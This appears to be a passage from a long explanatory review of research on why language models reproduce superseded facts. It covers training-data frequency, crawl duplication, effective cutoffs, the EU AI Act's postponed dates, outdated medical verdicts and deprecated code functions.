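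When the neutral texts supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. When they supported the first group nine times out of ten, the model favoured that group's version for the unconfirmed people too. This also happened when all the texts cited one newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. Li and colleagues used the same method to erase and then reverse the model's preference for newspapers over novels.

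An official amendment that competes with many informal pages has the advantage of formal style. It may also benefit from official text's record of agreement with other sources, since most sections of most statutes have not changed recently, and on those the official text agrees with nearly everything else in the corpus.

This may help less than the scores suggest, for two reasons. First, the old version of section 574b was also official, and lawyers quoted it in commentaries and handbooks as formal as the new text, so a preference for formal writing cannot separate the two versions. Second, the result with the volume numbers is slightly worrying. If most pages on a subject still repeat the old rule, recent sources disagree with the majority, and a model might learn to give them less weight. Li and colleagues did not test this, but their model did learn to sort texts by volume number when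 the numbers correlated with agreement.

The experiments also didn't test style against quantity. Both versions of every disputed fact appeared equally often, so a score of about 60% suggests that formality can influence which version the model favors when the counts are equal, but it doesn't show whether one gazette entry could outweigh fifty forum posts. All the experiments used further training on invented biographies, and pretraining on real text may work differently.

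A model can also give a false statement more probability when the statement is predictable, as a superseded rule is. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and varied how the wrong solution was chosen. In models with 418 million to about 3 billion weights, the correct solution received about 55% of the probability in the comparison condition. Its share fell to about 43% when the choice of wrong solution followed a pattern the model could learn, even though right and wrong solutions were still equally common. The correct solution remained more probable than the particular wrong one the pattern selected.

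### Whether a changed fact leaves several answers behind

If a corpus contains several versions of a fact, a model that matches their frequencies should spread its probability over all of them. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this spread in three models with about 7 billion weights each. It compared questions about facts with no recorded edits in Wikidata, a public database, with questions about facts that people had edited more than once. A third, smaller set of questions came from disputes on controversial Wikipedia pages.

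For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers were spread across the groups. They expected it to be higher for facts that change. They also gave each model a passage, sometimes with a substituted answer, and recorded how often the model switched to the passage's answer.

| Model | Spread of answers, unedited facts | Spread of answers, edited facts | Switched to the passage's answer, unedited facts | Switched to the passage's answer, edited facts |
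|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 78% | 61% |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 61% | 45% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more internal conflict over facts that change. Their figures for the spread of answers support this only weakly. Edited facts had the wider spread in two of the three models, by small margins, but the narrower spread in Llama 2. Results for disputed facts also varied by model, with the widest spread in two models and the narrowest in Qwen2.

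The test may also have been poor at detecting competing answers. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the questions correctly. A model that has never learned a fact will guess, and its guesses will be widely spread whether or not the corpus contained a conflict. Counting edits is also a rough way to identify changing facts, because people edit a database to fix mistakes as well as to record changes.

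The last two columns show that all three models revised their answers most readily on questions about facts that have never changed, which surprised the researchers. Among the edited facts, the more edits a fact had, the less Llama 2's answers tended to shift in response to a passage, though the correlation was modest (−0.27).

Llama 2's answers varied slightly less for edited facts than for unedited ones. This weak result is another reason for someone with a legal question not to rely on asking the model several times.

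### What a count of documents misses

In a real corpus, more people write about frequent facts than rare ones, in more styles and with more background, so a correlation between frequency and recall may partly reflect these differences. Experiments that insert or delete text can isolate the effect of repetition, but most so far have used invented facts or small models.

Counts of the documents that state a fact are imprecise. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents their method had marked as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that such overcounting may be why facts in natural text seem to need many more exposures than invented ones. When a law has been amended, documents that state the old rule can even be counted towards the new one. A search for documents that mention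 both section 574b and text form would find the September 2024 lecture by the judge Siegmund, which describes the writing requirement as the law in force.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) found that their models also learned facts better from text that named the subject explicitly. They trained models with up to 1 billion weights on a version of Wikipedia in which software had traced every mention of a person, place or organization, including indirect ones such as "the team". Articles about an amendment often refer to "the provision" or "the new rule" after the first sentence, so such passages may teach a model less than a simple count of repetitions implies.

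Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learned and forgot frequent facts more often during training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a similar cycle in finished models that researchers trained further on updated articles. The models briefly improved on frequently mentioned subjects and then got worse again, while they learned almost nothing about rare ones. A model may therefore learn an amendment to a well-known statute more easily than an amendment to an obscure regulation, even though the training data contains more outdated text about the well-known statute.

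Finally, the order of the training text matters, and it need not be chronological. A model may be trained on the magazine article from 2025 before the handbook from 2015. But placing current law last may not be enough to favour it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports training runs of OLMo 2 in which researchers inserted single copies of documents at known points. Versions of the model saved during training showed that most of each document's trace faded. At the end of training, the early documents' traces were about as strong as those of most later ones, over a span of 45 billion tokens.

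The final comparison hid this because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training. Traces of the later documents had less time to fade but were weaker to begin with, and in these runs the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers measured traces of whole documents, not recall of facts. If facts behave the same way, placing the newest statutes last would help only if the adjustments were still large enough for the model to learn from them.

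## Why superseded rules can outnumber current ones in training text

Reordering the training text doesn't change how much of it covers each version of a rule. The injury-reporting threshold example used an invented split of eighty passages with the old figure and twenty with the new one, but real corpora can be more lopsided.

### How old text accumulates

A page that was correct when published can stay online after the rule changes, and few people have a reason to correct it. A law firm that explained tenants' objections in a 2016 blog post gains little from revising it in 2025, and an old forum thread may have no editor.

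Web crawls keep collecting old pages. Many developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that repeatedly scans the web and publishes each scan as a "dump". A dump's date is when the crawler visited the pages, which may be years after people wrote them. A 2025 dump can therefore include a 2016 blog post, and a developer who combines several dumps may get the same post several times.

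Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it can miss copies that differ slightly from the original, such as a reprint on another website with different footnote numbers. Looser matching would catch more of these copies but might also remove text that isn't a duplicate. For example, the old and new versions of section 574b(1) of the German Civil Code are almost identical, so looser matching could discard the amended version as a duplicate and keep only the old one.

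Some commentary published after an amendment also states the old rule, because authors copy from earlier handbooks or because a book went to press just before the change.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a rule stood for 15 years before parliament replaced it, six months before a model's training text ends. Assume that every text on the subject states one version of the rule, that all writers switch to the new version on the day of the change, that no text disappears, and that the corpus contains each text once.

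If people publish at a constant rate, the new version has 0.5/15.5, or about 3%, of the mentions. If publication grows continuously at 20% a year, recent text counts for more. For every text published at the cutoff there are e^(−0.2a) texts from a years earlier, so the new version's share is:

Share = (1 − e^(−0.2 × 0.5)) / (1 − e^(−0.2 × 15.5)) ≈ 0.095 / 0.955 ≈ 10%

A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the old rule at least nine times out of ten in answer to an undated question. The new version's share rises as the cutoff moves further from the change:

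| Time from the change to the cutoff | New version's share, constant rate | New version's share, 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 10% |
| 2 years | 12% | 34% |
| 5 years | 25% | 64% |
| 10 years | 40% | 87% |
| 15 years | 50% | 95% |

If people write about the rule at a constant rate, text stating the new version takes 15 years to match the amount stating the old one. With growth, it takes about 3.3 years, because people write as much in that time as they did in the previous 15 years.

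Both waits get longer if some writers keep stating the old rule after it changes. If three in ten texts written after the change still state it, the new version's share after six months falls to about 2% if the rate of writing is constant and 7% if it grows. The new version catches up with the old one after 37.5 years at a constant rate and about six years with growth.

Repeated crawling could have a much larger effect. Suppose a crawler collects every page once a month and the developer keeps every copy. A page from the rule's first month then appears more than 180 times, and a page from the last month appears once. If pages were published at a constant rate, those with the new version would make up about 0.1% of the copies. This is an extreme case, since developers remove many duplicates.

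Publicity about an amendment reduces the superseded rule's lead. If an amendment caused people to write thirty times as much as usual for six months, there would be as much text about the new version as the old by the end of that period, even without long-term growth in how much people write.

### Measuring the effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how far a model's knowledge lags behind its stated cutoff. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model matches most closely. Finding this date requires access to the model's probabilities but not to its training data.

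For Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss per token, so a lower value means a better prediction. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. They rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. They advise treating the result as a spread of dates because the low points were not always sharp.

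They applied the method to models whose training data was public or at least described:

| Model | Wikipedia copy that the developers added | Last web crawl in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None | February 2023 | Around January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | Mid-2019 |
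| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | A few months before RedPajama's |
| OLMo | Early 2023 | June 2023 | Later than RedPajama's |

RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood almost four years earlier. The effective cutoff, meaning the date of the text a model predicts best, did not vary with model size within the Pythia family (460 million to 12 billion weights) or the LLaMA family (7 billion to 65 billion). This makes sense because the models in each family learned from the same text.

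Cheng and colleagues also tested three models whose developers had not released the training data, so nobody outside the companies could check the results against it. Llama 2 and Mistral again matched much older versions of Wikipedia, while Google's Gemma matched versions from roughly 2021.

The pattern differed for news articles, where the effective cutoff matched the stated one. Cheng and colleagues collected 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and tested the models whose web crawls ended by 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when the crawls stopped. Newspapers publish new articles without revising old ones, whereas successive versions of a Wikipedia article give a model conflicting completions of the same sentences. Cheng and colleagues group legal texts with Wikipedia as resources that people keep updating. A model could therefore describe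 an election in early 2020 and still reproduce a statute as it stood in 2018.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates when a model's training data ends by asking the model about recent events. This estimate can help a user tell whether an amendment came too late for the model to learn it, but not whether older text outweighs an amendment from before that date.

The Wikipedia test measures how well a model predicts the wording of a page, but most of that wording has nothing to do with facts that have changed. The rescaling also hides how much better the old version fits, so a clear low point in 2019 could reflect a small difference. Cheng and colleagues did not test any statutes. Their introduction gives a hypothetical example of a person who gets outdated tax advice because the model's effective cutoff for the tax code is a year before its stated one.

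Someone could run the test on a legal code with monthly versions of each section. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis with fewer articles and got consistent dates with as few as 100, but 50 were too few. Many codes have more than 100 sections. But most sections rarely change, so their versions would be identical from month to month and would help little in determining the date.

Researchers still use the method. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies the published code to five more models. It also tests two OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways, and finds that how recent their answers were did not clearly indicate which year they treated as current. An effective cutoff is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular amendment.

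### Why newer crawls still bring old text

To find out why the dates were so early, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents from a corpus and compared each with every monthly version of the article. They counted a document as a copy from the month of the closest version if the two texts differed by less than 20%. The months with the most copies tended to be those whose versions the models predicted best. A second count, based on short sequences of words, gave similar results.

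They identified two causes. The first is that duplicate removal misses many copies. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own website, but its articles came in through other sites. Two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty differed only in their reference numbers, because someone had added a reference earlier in the article. In C4, a widely used corpus built from a single April 2019 dump, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in spacing and line breaks. One version of the article on Adam Sandler appeared ten times, word for word, in RedPajama's web text, even though the developers had removed duplicate paragraphs.

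The second cause is that new dumps contain a lot of old text. A 2023 Wikipedia dump, for example, includes many article versions from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were from before 2023, even though a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 had been added. The old versions also tended to appear several times, while the added copy usually contained each article only once.

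Removing duplicates from training text can make a model's knowledge older, as it did with the Pythia models. The developers of their corpus deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the standard models had an effective cutoff close to that month. Versions trained on a deduplicated corpus had an earlier effective cutoff, because deduplication removed the extra copies of the newest version but left older versions from the web. A developer who wants a model to favor current law therefore needs to check which copies deduplication removes, as well as how many.

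The evidence for both causes comes from models released by early 2024. Developers may have improved their filters since then, but most do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't check.

### The new dates in the EU AI Act

Text about a rule can accumulate quickly before the rule takes effect, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It imposes its most extensive duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Commentary often gave only the first date.

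The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

A model whose training text ends before the change could at best have learned the new dates as a proposal, not as adopted law. A model with a later cutoff may have seen the adopted dates, but its training text could also include two years of articles, compliance guides and slides with the old ones. If people wrote about the Act at a constant rate, the new dates would have about a fifth of the mentions after six months. They would have as many mentions as the old dates only in August 2028, more than eight months after the Annex III duties begin. With 20%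 growth, the mentions would be equal around the start of 2028.

There are also many copies of the original Article 113, with the old dates. DATUREX, a Dresden firm that provides external data protection officers, reproduces it on a page labeled with the version date, 12 July 2024, and the retrieval date, 18 June 2026, when the text was still correct. The labels would help a careful reader who knew about the amendment, but each copy of the page trains a model to continue Article 113 with the old dates.

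Official sources also contribute to the problem. The current version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates, and an earlier version gives the old ones. A crawler that collected both would have two official pages with the same title and conflicting dates.

Even the amendment repeats the superseded dates. Its first recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes the Act as it stood before the amendment, with all rules applying by 2 August 2027. Recital 40 gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk duties, then explains the postponement and gives the new dates, which also appear in one of the amending points. Anyone who quotes only the first recital will therefore repeat an outdated statement.

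The Omnibus left 2 August 2026 in place for much of the Act, so a model can't correct itself by replacing every mention of that date with a later one. The transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply on that day, as did enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI models, although providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the Article 50 duty to mark AI-generated content. Correct statements about these provisions strengthen the link between the Act and 2 August 2026, which may make a model more likely to give that date for high-risk systems, where it is outdated.

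### Changed verdicts in medicine

Medical knowledge goes out of date in a similar way, and some of the evidence includes counts from a real corpus. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses all the available studies on a medical question and often updates its reviews when new ones appear. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

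The researchers collected reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had a language model turn each one into a question with one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced 16,501 questions. Two annotators checked 100 of them and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the answers correct. For 512 research questions, the verdict had changed between versions of a review, and the annotators checked all of these by hand. Eight models then answered the questions without consulting any documents.

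| Model | Gave the outdated verdict |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% |

Exactly one of the three possible answers is the outdated verdict, so a model that chose at random would give it about 33% of the time. With 512 questions, chance alone would usually produce a figure between about 29% and 37%. Only the top three models are clearly above that range.

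Even those three may not have memorized old reviews. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so cautious answers can look like outdated knowledge in this test. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 237 of the 512 outdated verdicts (46%), even if its training data contained no reviews.

Vladika and colleagues also scored the answers against both the old and the latest verdicts using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Six models scored 0.2 to 4.8 points higher against the old verdicts, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher against the latest ones. A model that always answered "not enough information" would score about 21 against the old verdicts and 16 against the latest. That gap of about 5 points is larger than any of the six models' gaps, so these scores don't establish that the models had learned outdated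 medicine either.

Vladika and colleagues have some evidence independent of these scores. When they read many of the models' explanations, references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. On the full set of questions, the models' average score was also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. They point out that the models' training text ran into 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years before. The decline fits the idea that recent findings were in the corpus but were mentioned less often, though newer reviews may also ask harder questions.

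The corpus counts support the first half of that idea. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the open corpus they identify as OLMo 2's training data, for the title of every review. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They suggest that the older reviews had had more time to spread across the web, much as in the example with a constant rate of publication.

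But a mention of a title doesn't show which verdict the text reports, and if an update keeps the earlier review's title, a search counts mentions of both. OLMo 2, the only model with such counts, also gave the fewest outdated verdicts, which fits poorly with the frequency explanation. This does not refute the explanation, since OLMo 2 may have learned too little about most of these reviews to favour either verdict. The study's evidence that old findings get more mentions is therefore stronger than its evidence that the extra mentions caused the models' errors.

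### When recent text has the majority

Web training text as a whole may well lean towards recent years, because people publish more online than they used to, old sites disappear, and newer crawls contain newer pages.

*No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect evidence of this shift. The researchers trained small models on Common Crawl text from 2013, 2016 and 2020, then tested how well each predicted sentences from 2011 news articles. Models trained on later crawls made worse predictions, so later crawls must differ more from the news of 2011. However, the experiment did not measure how old the pages were, and changes in the style or subject of web pages could have had the same effect.

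A corpus that leans towards recent years can still contain mostly outdated text about a particular rule. In the example with 20% growth, half the text is less than about three and a quarter years old at the cutoff, yet 90% of the mentions are of the old rule because it changed only six months before the cutoff. If the rule had changed five years before the cutoff, the same growth would give the new version a clear majority of the mentions.

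The balance also depends on how much people wrote about each version. People had written about the AI Act's old dates for only two years, so six months of coverage at four times the earlier rate would produce as much text about the new dates. An amendment to an obscure reporting threshold may attract only a handful of articles, so text about the old version could remain in the majority for decades.

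Someone with access to the training corpus can check whether outdated statements of a rule outnumber current ones, but they need more than a keyword search. A search for "AI Act" and "2 August 2026" would find both outdated pages about high-risk systems and correct pages about transparency. If the corpus is undisclosed, an outsider can at most compare how well the model predicts the old and new wording, and only if the developer gives access to the model's probabilities.

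## Why a model that has learned the current fact may still give the old one

A model may have learned the new wording of a rule even if it assigns the old wording a higher probability. Researchers have tested for this by trying to get the model to give the current answer without teaching it that answer.

### Moving a model's answers to a later year

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. The researchers used Wikipedia tables and GPT-4 to produce 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared a model's answers with the correct ones for every year using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words two answers share.

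Llama 2, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of September 2022, matched the answers for 2019 best. The version with 70 billion weights scored only 17.2 against the answers for 2022. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained the finished model a little further) on 5,000 of the questions with their 2022 answers, without adding dates to the questions in training or in the test. Its score for 2022 rose 62%, to 27.9.

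The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model had little chance to learn the test answers during fine-tuning. It had probably learned many of them in pretraining and after fine-tuning gave them instead of older ones. A prompt that stated the year and gave five example questions raised the score to 27.4, almost as much as fine-tuning did, without changing the weights. The researchers also scored each answer against whichever year it fitted best. That score hardly changed, from 55.9 to 55.4, so the fine-tuned model gave later answers, but no more answers that had been correct at some time.

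Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely learned the expected form of answer. Fine-tuning it on answers from random years did not shift its answers towards the present, while fine-tuning it on Natural Questions, an older set of questions and answers, shifted them towards 2017. Post-training on example answers that have gone out of date can therefore make a model's answers older. Ordinary assistant training did not fix outdated answers either. Tülu 2, an assistant built on Llama 2, scored 16.2 against the answers for 2022, slightly worse than Llama 2 itself.

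A score of 27.9 is still low, and some of the 2022 answers became correct only after the cutoff. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 towards various years, it scored highest when the target was 2019. They suspect the corpus contained too little text about the most recent years. The gain was larger for subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. If the same is true of legal knowledge, this kind of adjustment would help most with widely discussed amendments and least with obscure ones. But Meta did not publish Llama 2's corpus, so the researchers could not check which answers it contained.

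### When a date reverses the preference

A later study, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tests individual facts instead of average scores. It defines a "parametric temporal conflict" as a case where a model gives the old answer more probability when the question has no date, but gives the newer answer much more probability when the question has a suitable date. The term refers to the parameters, or weights, in which a model stores what it has learned. The newer answer is then a dispreferred fact.

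The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. They used software to keep only direct handovers in which the earlier person had served for a minimum time. For each change, they asked a model who "is" the holder of the office, and then who "was" the holder as of a date in the newer person's term. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names rather than having it write an answer, and averaged over tokens so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

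The researchers tested four base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained. Such a model gives one name more probability than the other even if it has learned neither, and adding a date to the question might reverse that meaningless preference. They therefore applied a recovery filter, keeping a record only if the newer name had an average log probability of at least −3 per token as an answer to the dated question.

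This corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token, so a two-token name could pass with a total probability of only 0.25%. The filter removes names to which the model assigns very low probability, but the model may still never produce the names that remain. Stricter and looser thresholds changed the rates of conflict but not the order of the models.

| Model | Conflicts (share of retained records) | Reversed by a date prefix | Reversed by asking for the current fact | Reversed by steering | Reversed by a random change |
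|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 101 (4.1%) | 61% | 42% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 248 (7.1%) | 78% | 28% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 (8.5%) | 79% | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 (10.3%) | 81% | 19% | 38% | 31% |

Conflicts were uncommon. All four models gave the old name more probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of the 8,746 records, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 did so in roughly 4,700 records, but only 596 of these, about 13%, were conflicts that passed the filter. For the smallest model, the share was about 2%. In some of the other records, the model had never learned the newer name, and in some it had probably learned the name too weakly for a date to bring it out. These rates do not apply to real questions, because the researchers selected facts that had changed rather than sampling what people ask.

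Adding a short date prefix, such as "In 2021:", before the undated question reversed the preference in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. However, a record counted as a conflict only if a date had already reversed the preference with a different wording of the question. The percentages therefore measure how often the effect persists when the question is reworded. A date would correct a much smaller share of outdated answers in general.

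An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked far less well, reversing only 15% to 42% of the conflicts. The comparison is a little unfair, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions. But there is also reason to expect a date to work better, because "2021" is much more common in text from 2021 and later, while people wrote "current" in every year the corpus covers, so that word is weak evidence of when a text was written.

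#### Looking inside the model

Hossain and colleagues also examined how the date changes the model's internal calculations. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the dated question and saves one layer's activations at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on the undated question and replaces that layer's activations at the last token with the saved ones. If the preferred name changes, the saved activations carried enough information to reverse the choice.

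Patching the most effective layer reversed 72% to 85% of the conflicts, depending on the model. This supports the claim that a model can hold both names and that its internal state determines which one the model gives. It is weaker evidence about where the preference arises, because the most effective layers came late in the stack, and in Llama 3.1 it was the last one. By that point a model has nearly finished computing its next token, so the saved activations contain much of the dated answer.

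The steering test uses less information about each answer. The researchers averaged the change that a date made to the model's activations across many conflicts, then added this average change while the model processed undated questions. Any large enough disturbance might change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied, so they repeated the test with a random change of the same size.

Steering clearly beat the random change in the two Qwen models, but the difference was only five percentage points in Mistral and seven in Llama 3.1. The random change alone reversed 18% to 31% of the conflicts, which suggests that the models often preferred the old name by only a small margin. In a separate test on offices the researchers had not used to compute the average, steering reversed 32% to 54% of the conflicts but also changed the preferred name in 15% to 22% of records without a conflict.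 Hossain and colleagues present steering as a measuring tool, not a remedy.

#### Is frequency the cause?

The researchers suspect that models give old facts because those facts appeared more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They did not count how often either name appeared in a corpus.

The timing of the conflicts fits the frequency explanation. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Only Llama 3.1, which has a later cutoff, still had many conflicts for changes between 2022 and 2024. When a change comes so close to the cutoff, the new name has little time to become as common in the corpus as the old one. A direct test would use a model with a public corpus, such as OLMo, and check whether the date becomes less effective the more the old name outnumbers the new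 one in the corpus.

Different models mostly had conflicts over different facts. Of the records that all four runs shared, 1,287 were conflicts for at least one model, but only six were conflicts for all four, partly because the smallest model had so few. Mistral and Llama 3.1 had 193 conflicts in common, about 40% of Mistral's total. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question may therefore get the old answer from one and the current answer from the other. The disagreement would not show which is right, but it would be a reason to look the answer up.

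The study's main weakness is that it compares two names supplied by the researchers. When the models wrote freely, they often produced a definition or something else that was not a name, and none of the interventions consistently produced the newer name. The study therefore shows that a date can change which of two answers a base model ranks higher, but not how often it changes the answer a finished assistant gives to a user.

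### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* casts doubt on the idea that models give old answers because they treat an earlier year as the present. The researchers gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" for a range of years and compared the probability of the past-tense verbs "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The current year implied by a model's verb tense is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely.

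Across 13 base models, the current year implied by a model's verbs differed from its training cutoff by about ten months on average. Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia test gave much earlier dates for some of the same models. The larger OLMo 2 model, for example, was trained on text up to December 2023. Its verbs implied that the current year was 2024, but it best predicted the September 2018 versions of Wikipedia articles. The two tests measure different things. Nearly all recent writing helps a model learn which years are in the past, while only a few recent documents state a particular amended fact.

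The study's 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics and the latest winners of several Nobel Prizes, show the same gap. The researchers had two base versions of OLMo 2 complete sentences about these facts, and counted an answer as current if it was correct at some point in 2023. The models gave a current answer 4% of the time, an older one 81% of the time and an invalid one 15% of the time. After post-training, they declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave fewer invalid answers, and the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff.

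A model can reflect the right year in its grammar and still complete a sentence about "the most recent" Olympics with an old host city. One possible explanation is that its training text comes from many periods, and writers have used this phrase after every Games. But the researchers did not repeat the questions with a date, so the 81% may include both answers that the models had learned but ranked lower and answers that they never learned.

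Researchers tested what happens when a developer states the year in the system prompt, the text an assistant receives before the user's first message. They fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the current year as 2023, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the current year, the model stated the new one 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its grammar matched the new one only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

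Larger and newer models showed a similar gap between the year they stated and the grammar they used. When the system prompt gave the target year, the Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights always stated that year, but their grammar matched it only about 1% of the time. Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion weights did best, at 53%.

Most of the target years were decades or centuries away from any date a developer would put in a real system prompt. When the target was 2029, the small OLMo 2 model's grammar did shift to 2029, so a realistic shift of a few years may be easier than the 1.7% suggests. The experiment also did not test whether the system prompt changed the models' answers to factual questions. It does show that a correct statement of today's date is poor evidence that a model has adjusted everything else to that date. For example, an assistant may tell a tenant that it is 2026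 and still describe the form requirement that applied in 2024.

### How the style of a prompt selects an era

A prompt can point to a period without containing a date. Computer code provides good evidence of this, because programmers' tools change on recorded dates and software can check which version a model used. Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions maintained by other people. When the maintainers replace a function, they often mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works for now but programmers should stop using it. A deprecated function is like a superseded rule in that it has an official replacement but is still used in a large body of older text.

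Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They searched public code for passages that used either function, cut each passage off just before the line containing the function, and had seven models write the next line. About a third of the 28,125 prompts came from code that used the deprecated function, and the rest from code that used its replacement.

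Among completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement, the models chose the deprecated one in 70% to 90% of cases when the preceding code came from a passage that used it. That fell to between 9% and 18% when the code came from a passage with the replacement. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 86% and 18%.

The same model could produce either the deprecated function or its replacement, depending largely on the surrounding code. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in the six models whose probabilities they could read. On average, the deprecated function was more probable after old-style code and the replacement was more probable after up-to-date code. Overall frequency cannot explain this pattern, because passages with the replacement were about twice as common in the public code they found, yet the deprecated function was still more probable after old-style code. The probability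 of each version depends on how common it is in text that resembles the prompt.

The clues to a passage's age can be almost as explicit as a date. One passage checks that the user has at least version 1.9 of the machine-learning library PyTorch, which is when the maintainers deprecated the old function. Other passages differ only in their variable names or in the other functions they use. On average, the old and new passages for a given function shared only about 27% of these names.

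The models chose deprecated functions more often when a change left the surrounding code much the same. In version 1.9, PyTorch's maintainers moved many functions to a different package without altering how programmers use them, and the models chose deprecated PyTorch functions in roughly 50% to 70% of the relevant completions. For NumPy, where old and new passages had little in common, the figure was below 20%. Seaborn, another library, fit the pattern less well, with equally dissimilar passages but rates of 20% to 60%. Still, the pattern suggests that models may have difficulty with amendments like the one to section 574b. A tenant who wants to object to a termination describes the same flat, landlord and hardship in 2025 as in 2024, so nothing in the description indicates which version of the law applies.

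Only 9% to 23% of all completions used either function, so the study's percentages describe a minority of what the models wrote. The passages also came from public code, so the models may have been trained on some of them and reproduced the original next line from memory. A test with newly written code in an old style would distinguish memory from a more general response to style.

The models in that study are now old, but researchers still report the problem. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs both with deprecated functions allowed and with them rejected. The baseline model scored 30.5% when they were allowed and 22.0% when they were rejected, so more than a quarter of the programs accepted under the looser rule relied on deprecated functions. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), ChatGPT wrote a program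 of about 60 lines that failed to run because three lines used outdated locations for a library's components.

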